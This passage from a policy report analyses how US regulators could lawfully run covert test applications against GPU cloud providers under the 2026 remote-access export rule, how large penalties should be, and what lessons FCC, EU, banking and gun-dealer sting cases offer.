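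The argument against the rule starts with BIS's earlier advice that a firm providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress would have to change the statute first. WilmerHale add that BIS described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, and they take this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

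The National Law Review explains that an October 2023 rule restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and that BIS now says those words always covered rented computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale report a narrower reading, in which the October 2023 rule applies when a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total compute. A testing programme doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because it records what a provider does after the new rule took effect.

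The wider question of whether BIS had the power to make the rule may not reach a court until BIS penalises somebody. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's rulemaking from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, but a penalised provider could challenge that power in its defence. Since 2024, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A fine based mainly on a covert test would be a risky first case for BIS, because the provider could attack both the rule and the test.

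### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would settle much of the argument by adding an express power to "regulate the remote access of items". It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an American-controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The item doesn't have to be abroad, so BIS could also write rules for data centres in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover.

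The bill doesn't mention customer screening or test applicants, and BIS would still have to issue regulations. It would also make private testing riskier. It would extend the 2018 Act's ban on false statements to remote access, and would broaden the part that now covers "any export control document or any report" to "any document or report". A researcher who hid an invented owner from a cloud provider would be closer to breaking export law than today. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts tests BIS has approved in writing.

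The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate still had not passed it in mid-November, when ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relayed a CNBC report that Nvidia had been warning customers about the bill.

Other chip bills have a better chance of passing this year. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and the Remote Access Security Act isn't one of them. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, has gained White House provisions on Chinese access to chips through overseas data centres, so Congress might still legislate on remote access through that bill. On 3 December the Banking Committee's chair,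 Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the size of the House vote suggests that the Remote Access Security Act has support in both parties.

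### Testing across borders

Most providers the November rule targets are abroad, where American exemptions don't protect a tester. A BIS contractor who misleads Singapore's company registry is subject to Singapore's law. In Switzerland it is a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state without permission. BIS could hire testers who stay in the United States, but the provider's country may still regard an online application as an act on its territory.

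The straightforward solution is to ask the host government. It could run the tests itself, or let BIS run them and tell its own police. But more people will then know about the tests, and a government that has sought data-centre investment may not want its providers to fail. A small group of officials could approve a testing period without learning which providers or company names are involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has ways to persuade governments to agree to covert tests. Under the November rule, most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS will consider how well each country coordinates with it on enforcement when reviewing licence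 applications. Agreeing to covert tests would be an obvious way to show such coordination. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

The licences could also require the data centre's operator to agree, as a condition of receiving chips, that BIS or an approved auditor may apply as a customer under a false identity up to a set number of times a year, and that it won't treat these applications as a breach of its terms. The operator would know that tests were coming, but not when or from whom. Its consent would remove most of the contract problem and much of the computer-misuse problem, but it wouldn't make a forged passport legal. It also wouldn't bind a reseller of the operator's capacity unless the operator's contract with the reseller contains the same clause.

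Some operators would escape this condition. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies don't need the licence for those five countries if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The separate control on serving restricted companies does apply to them, but a provider that claims to have no such customers above the threshold won't apply for that licence either. To reach these operators, BIS would have to write the testing clause into the rule's standard for "sufficient information". Chip sellers could add it to their own contracts sooner. According to ABP Live's account of the CNBC report, Nvidia refuses to sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, so it already sets conditions on how buyers use its chips.

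Local private auditors could then make the applications. They know the language and the registry, and the operator's consent protects them better than an American exemption would. The auditors should still get the host government's approval and a letter to show the police.

Congress may give BIS a related power, to require on-site audits of exported chips. The Chip Security Act is one of the three bills in the Senate's defence package. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the security measures Commerce could require. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so a site could hide the evidence in time. The audits would check where the chips are, but BIS would still need consent from the data centre or its government to find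 out who can rent them.

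## Turning test results into penalties

Once a regulator can test providers lawfully, it has to decide what happens to those that fail. The usual starting point is a condition the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. An offence stops being worthwhile when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the offender gains. A cloud provider gains from lax screening by saving money on checks and by profiting from customers it would have rejected after a careful check.

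### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose lax screening saves a provider $300,000 a year in staff and software and brings in $700,000 a year of profit from customers it should have refused. If the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent a year, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to outweigh that $1 million gain. If the chance is 50 per cent, anything over $2 million is enough.

Those figures assume that careful providers never pay. In practice they sometimes fail tests too, so the regulator should compare the two chances:

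(chance of a penalty if lax − chance of a penalty if careful) × penalty > gain from being lax

If lax and careful providers were equally likely to pay a fine, it would give nobody a reason to improve, however large it was.

The chance of a penalty is often low. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that the federal firearms agency, ATF, audits between 12 and 40 per cent of American gun dealers in a five-year period. Most of the dealers it finds breaking the rules keep their licences. In theory, bigger fines can make up for a low chance of being penalised, but a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. He was writing about individual offenders, and companies may weigh penalties more rationally. Still, his finding is a reason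 to fund more tests before asking Congress for bigger fines.

### How many failures should count

Suppose the regulator tests each large provider four times a year, using different applicants. A lax provider fails half of its tests and a careful one fails 5 per cent. The regulator could penalise any failure, or wait until a provider has failed twice in the same year.

By the formula given earlier, the lax provider fails at least once in 94 per cent of years and the careful one in 19 per cent. To find the chance of two or more failures, the regulator subtracts the chance of exactly one, which is 25 per cent for the lax provider (4 × 0.5 × 0.5³) and 17 per cent for the careful one (4 × 0.05 × 0.95³).

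| Penalty after | Lax provider pays | Careful provider pays | Smallest fine that outweighs a $1 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 94% of years | 19% of years | $1.33 million |
| Two or more failures | 69% of years | 1.4% of years | $1.48 million |

Fining providers only after a second failure lets some lax ones go unpunished each year, so the fine has to be about 12 per cent larger. But the careful provider's expected cost falls from about $250,000 a year to $21,000. The difference matters even more if most providers are careful. With 5 lax providers and 25 careful ones, penalising any failure would punish about five lax providers and five careful ones in an average year. Requiring two failures would punish three or four lax providers a year and about one careful provider every three years.

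Most small providers would get only one test a year under the programme costed earlier, so they could never fail twice. For them, the regulator could respond to a failure with three more tests and impose a penalty if the provider fails any of those. The lax provider would then be penalised in 44 per cent of years and the careful one in 0.7 per cent. The follow-up tests would cost little, because careful providers would rarely need them.

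If one missing question on a form makes a provider fail four tests, the regulator should count one failure until the provider has had time to correct the form. A careful provider should almost never approve an applicant whose exact name is on a sanctions list, so one such failure might justify a penalty, but a single failure to trace a parent company through two filings shouldn't.

A provider that also turns away most of the legitimate controls shouldn't earn any leniency for stopping bad applicants.

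### Liability for outcomes and for procedures

A regulator can penalise a provider for serving a restricted company, or for having unreasonable checks, whoever its customers are. If providers are liable for outcomes, the government doesn't need to specify the right checks. The provider, which knows its business better, will choose them to avoid the penalty. But this only works if the government finds out about the restricted company, which a good front company is designed to prevent. It also punishes careful providers that were unlucky. A test with an invented customer doesn't give a restricted company access, so it can lead to a penalty only if the provider is liable for its procedures.

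American telecoms regulation mixes the two. On 4 February 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a penalty of nearly $4.5 million against Telnyx, a company that carries phone calls over the internet. According to *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), the proposal was the agency's first action claiming violations of its rule that phone companies must know their customers. A customer using fake names and addresses had made about 1,800 recorded scam calls on its first day, some to FCC staff and their families, before Telnyx cut it off.

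Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025) reports that Telnyx had collected names, email addresses, physical addresses and internet addresses but, in the FCC's view, did nothing to corroborate them. The FCC also noted that the customer had paid in Bitcoin, but did not base the violation on that. The law firm HWG LLP concludes from the notice that a phone company can't accept a customer's information without checking it, and that quickly detecting and blocking illegal calls won't protect it from liability. GPU providers would probably want to use the same defence, since they can cut off a suspicious customer at any time.

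Telnyx (2025) denied the allegations and said that FCC regulations have long accepted that perfection is not required. Mondaq's *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced* objected that the FCC was charging $2,500 a call for one or two screening mistakes, under a 2021 requirement on which it had given the industry little guidance. This is a fair criticism of how the FCC set the amount, because the alleged fault was in Telnyx's screening procedure but the fine depended on how many calls the scammers made. If they had made 18 calls, the same fault would have cost Telnyx $45,000.

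The notice is only a proposal, and no final penalty appears to be public. One commissioner dissented because of *Jarkesy*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that people facing certain civil fraud penalties are entitled to a jury trial. A provider might raise a similar objection to a fine from BIS, which also imposes civil penalties through its own proceedings. The accusation still had consequences. In a document quoted by The National Law Review, the FCC later cited the notice as "finding insufficient know-your customer practices", although it had not made a final finding. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Telnyx (2026) cited the FCC's later support for readmitting it to the industry group that traces illegal calls.

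The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) against another company, Voxbeam, rests on a much clearer rule. American carriers may not accept certain calls from a foreign phone company that is not listed in an FCC database. The FCC says Voxbeam accepted such calls over four days in 2025, and proposed another $4.5 million penalty. Anyone can check whether a company was listed on a given day. A cloud regulator that wants to fine providers should start with rules like this one, such as a requirement to ask every large customer who its ultimate parent is.

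### How a covert test became evidence against Temu

The clearest case of a regulator using covert purchases to show that a company's procedures were inadequate comes from consumer protection. The European Commission explains in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) that large online platforms must assess the risks their services create. It had an independent organisation buy products anonymously on Temu, an online marketplace. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed a medium or high risk.

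The Commission fined Temu for its inadequate 2024 risk assessment, not for selling those chargers and toys. The assessment relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. The test purchases were evidence that the assessment was wrong, alongside Temu's own documents and data from customs and product-safety authorities. The fine did not depend on the few products the testers happened to choose.

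A cloud regulator could use tests in the same way. Suppose a provider certifies that it identifies the ultimate owner of every large customer, and then approves several invented companies without asking who owns them. The regulator can penalise the provider for the certificate it chose to sign, using the tests as part of the proof. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have helped, because it prohibits false or misleading statements to the department and treats a statement as continuing in effect until the provider corrects it. A provider that learned of a gap in its screening and didn't correct its certificate would therefore risk a penalty.

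The Commission took 19 months to move from opening its case in October 2024 to imposing the fine in May 2026. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision did not reflect its current systems. The Commission gave Temu until 28 August to submit a plan to fix the problems, and could impose periodic penalties if it did not comply. A cloud provider could rewrite its sign-up process several times in 19 months, so a regulator should date every test and repeat a few shortly before imposing a penalty.

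New York requires companies that sell guns there to keep "reasonable controls" against unlawful sales, and they can be held liable if their procedures are inadequate. A federal appeals court has let the law stand, according to Napoli Shkolnik, a law firm that represents plaintiffs in such cases. Legislators who write "reasonable" don't have to list every check, but courts then have to decide what the word means, usually after something has gone wrong.

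### What a failed test proves under export law

A violation of the BIS rule of November 2026 depends on "knowledge", so the rule doesn't penalise weak screening alone. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

A data centre that approves an invented company with an invented Chinese parent has not made an unlicensed supply, because no restricted company has received any computing power. Export law also prohibits attempts, so the approval could be an attempted violation if the salesperson believed the parent was Chinese and went ahead without a licence. But a salesperson who never asked about the parent was careless and did not attempt a violation.

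The test becomes more useful after the regulator tells the provider about it, because the provider then knows that its checks miss a parent company listed in a public registry. If it changes nothing and a real restricted company later gets through the same gap, BIS can argue that the provider consciously disregarded a fact it had in writing. A dated notice, with a reply from the provider, would be stronger evidence in such a case than the test log.

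BIS could also penalise a data centre through its chip suppliers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre's unresolved failure to account for its customers creates a presumption that the supplier had knowledge. BIS could tell a supplier that a data centre had failed its tests and ask what the supplier had done to check. If the data centre couldn't explain how it had fixed its screening, the supplier would be unwise to ship more chips without a licence. A delayed shipment might hurt a growing GPU cloud more than a fine.

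The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal was more direct, since failing to implement a customer identification programme would itself be a violation. A failed test could then be direct evidence of a violation, though the provider would argue that one lapse doesn't mean it had failed to implement the programme.

The legal maximums are similar under both regimes:

| | 2024 proposal (not in force) | Export Control Reform Act (in force) |
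|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty per violation | $250,000 before inflation, or twice the transaction if greater | $300,000 before inflation, or twice the transaction if greater |
| After the January 2025 inflation adjustment | $377,700 | $374,474 |
| Criminal penalty for wilful violations | Up to $1 million; up to 20 years in prison for individuals | The same |
| Other | Loss of an exemption at any time | Loss of licences and of the right to deal in American exports |

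A failed test normally involves no underlying transaction, so the first limit would apply, and a single penalty of $377,700 is less than a third of the $1.33 million needed in the earlier example. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, point out that fines under this framework can become substantial when there are several violations or a violation continues. The regulator could treat each inadequately checked account as a separate violation, but it would need an audit to find those accounts.

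If a provider actually serves a restricted company, the larger limit applies. Renting out 800 H100s at $2.50 an hour each brings in about $17.5 million a year. If BIS treats the rental as the transaction, the maximum civil penalty is twice that, or $35 million. At a 30 per cent margin, the provider's profit is $5.3 million, so even the maximum penalty deters it only if the chance of paying is above 15 per cent. BIS might instead base the penalty on the value of the chips.

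### Choosing a response

A fine is one of several responses, and usually not the first one to try.

| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice and time to repair | First failures and faults in forms or software | Other providers learn nothing from it |
| Re-test | After any repair | A pass may be luck |
| Published score | Providers whose customers or suppliers care about it | Can direct evaders to weak providers |
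| Fine | Repeated failures and ignored notices | May be small next to one large contract |
| Outside monitor | Firms whose managers resisted the repair | Expensive, and the monitor needs full access |
| Limit on new large customers | Firms that can't yet check them | Someone has to verify the limit |
| Loss of a licence or exemption | Firms that lied or refused to improve | So severe that officials hesitate to use it |
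| Exclusion from government contracts | Large clouds that sell to the state | Doesn't affect firms without such contracts |

Under the 2024 proposal, if Commerce found that a provider's written programme fell short, it would have to describe the shortcomings and give the provider a reasonable time to resubmit. A provider facing a civil penalty would have 30 days to petition against it. Revoking an exemption is a natural response to failed tests, because a provider gets the exemption by persuading Commerce that it is good at detecting abuse.

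Limits on new customers need checking too. In October 2024 the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined Starling Bank £29 million, after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. Starling had found that since 2017 its software had screened customers against only part of the sanctions list. In 2021 it had agreed not to open accounts for new high-risk customers until it improved its controls, but it then opened over 54,000 accounts for them. A test applicant with a high-risk profile would have had a good chance of exposing that breach much earlier. The FCA could fine the bank for inadequate controls and a broken commitment without proving that a particular sanctioned person had moved money.

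TD Bank's penalty the same month was much larger. The bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It also had to accept outside monitors, and a banking regulator capped the size of its American retail business. A similar cap seems well suited to GPU clouds. The regulator could bar a provider from accepting new customers above 100 GPUs until it had passed a round of tests. The longer the provider delayed, the more sales it would lose.

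Very severe penalties are hard to sustain. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had lied to the agency about disciplining staff who had broken export rules. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. In June the government agreed to lift the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow and a compliance team chosen by BIS. If officials can only choose between a mild warning and a ban that would close the company, they will probably rely on the warning.

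The FCC has made exclusion routine by handing part of the work to other companies. In August 2025 it removed 1,203 phone companies from its database, and other carriers are not allowed to accept their calls, as the Voxbeam case showed. BIS could list data centres that had not fixed their screening and require chip suppliers to check the list. Excluding firms from federal contracts would hurt Amazon and Microsoft far more than a specialist cloud in Malaysia with no American government customers. American procurement rules also allow exclusion only to protect the government, so a firm could contest an exclusion that looked like punishment.

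### Stings against gun dealers

The best evidence that covert tests followed by penalties can reduce harm comes from American gun shops. People who can't legally buy a gun sometimes send a "straw purchaser", who fills in the forms and buys the gun for them. This is much like a restricted company using a front company to rent GPUs.

In November 1998, Chicago police stings caught blatantly illegal sales by many of the dozen dealers that had sold the most guns later used in crime (Webster, 2003). Prosecutors charged several of the dealers, and the city sued. In Detroit and the surrounding county, one officer posed as someone barred from buying a gun and another offered to sign for it. The Nation reports that dealers made the sale in nine of ten filmed attempts.

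*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers (2006)*, by Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, tracked guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of their sale in a shop, because such guns often came from straw purchases. After the stings, the flow of these guns fell abruptly by 46 per cent in Chicago (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 59 per cent) and gradually in Detroit. It did not change significantly in Gary, Indiana, which also ran stings, and it did not fall in the comparison cities at the time of the Chicago and Detroit stings.

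The Chicago figure covers the whole city, so buyers did not simply get as many new guns as before from other shops. Webster infers that dealers the police had not caught also became more careful. That is encouraging for cloud regulation, where an evader refused by one provider can try the next. However, the study did not count older guns, so it can't show whether criminals turned to theft or second-hand sales. It also can't separate the effect of the stings from that of the lawsuits and publicity, and nobody has explained why Gary was different.

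New York went further in 2006 by sending private investigators with hidden cameras to out-of-state dealers that earlier investigations had linked to trafficking. Most still refused the sale, and the city filed a federal lawsuit against the 15 that allegedly allowed it, according to Fox News (2015). Two of the shops settled early. They agreed to let a court-appointed supervisor watch their sales for three years, with the three years restarting after any violation, and the city dropped its claim for damages in return. *Access Denied (2013)* reports that the city eventually sued 27 dealers and that 24 settled.

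Webster (2025), in *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH*, covers ten of the 24 dealers, the ones for which he could get sales records. The probability that New York police would later recover a gun sold by one of these ten fell by 82 per cent. This probably overstates what a test alone can do, because the settlements also required better sales practices under supervision. New York had also picked dealers with bad records, which tend to improve somewhat anyway, and the other 14 may have done worse. Webster was writing as a paid expert for the city of Philadelphia in a lawsuit against gun dealers.

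The same report suggests that penalties may not be enough without follow-up. A 2016 ATF inspection found that one of the Philadelphia shops had knowingly made a straw sale. ATF fined the shop and temporarily suspended its licence, but Webster saw no sign that its practices had changed substantially since. He recommends at least five years of court supervision, with the supervisor running random integrity tests.

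Publicity can work without a fine, at least while it lasts. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) report in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* that one Milwaukee shop had sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from criminals soon after sale. In May 1999, days after news reports that it led the country in guns traced to crime, the shop stopped selling the cheap handguns that criminals favoured. The number of its guns that police recovered from someone other than the buyer within a year of sale fell by 66 per cent, and even among other types of gun it fell by 48 per cent.

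In 2003 Congress restricted the release of data tracing guns to dealers. Webster found that the shop's figure then rose by 203 per cent, roughly back to where it had started (0.34 × 3.03 ≈ 1.03). Other dealers' figures did not follow the same pattern. This is one shop, but it suggests that a cloud regulator could lose most of the benefit of publishing scores if it stopped after two years.

### Credit for providers that report themselves

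Some people who run compliance programmes argue that punishing failures makes companies hide them. A provider that expects a fine for every weakness may stop testing its own staff, or have outside lawyers run the tests so it can keep the results confidential. The argument is strong for problems that only the provider knows about, but much weaker for a regulator's covert tests, because the regulator already has the results. The regulator can therefore punish repeated failures of its own tests and be much more lenient about problems that a provider finds and reports itself.

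How much to reduce the penalty for a self-reported violation depends on the chance that the regulator would have found it anyway. Under its guidelines, BIS roughly halves the starting penalty for a company that discloses its own violation, and since 2024 it has counted a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant one against the company. Suppose the full penalty is $2 million and reporting reduces it to $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, hiding the violation costs $400,000 on average, so a provider interested only in money stays silent. With a 50 per cent discount, reporting saves money only when the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent, and few front companies are that easy to find.

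The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive all of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds the violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule.

A cloud regulator could copy this. Suppose a provider sends an invented customer to its own sales team and discovers that its form has no question about lenders. It adds one, rechecks its existing customers, finds two that a Chinese lender may control and reports both. The provider should pay no fine for the faulty form, and at most give up the profit from those two accounts if the law barred it from serving them. The credit shouldn't cover a provider that already knew who controlled the two customers, or one that reports the fault only after hearing that the regulator's tester got through the same gap.
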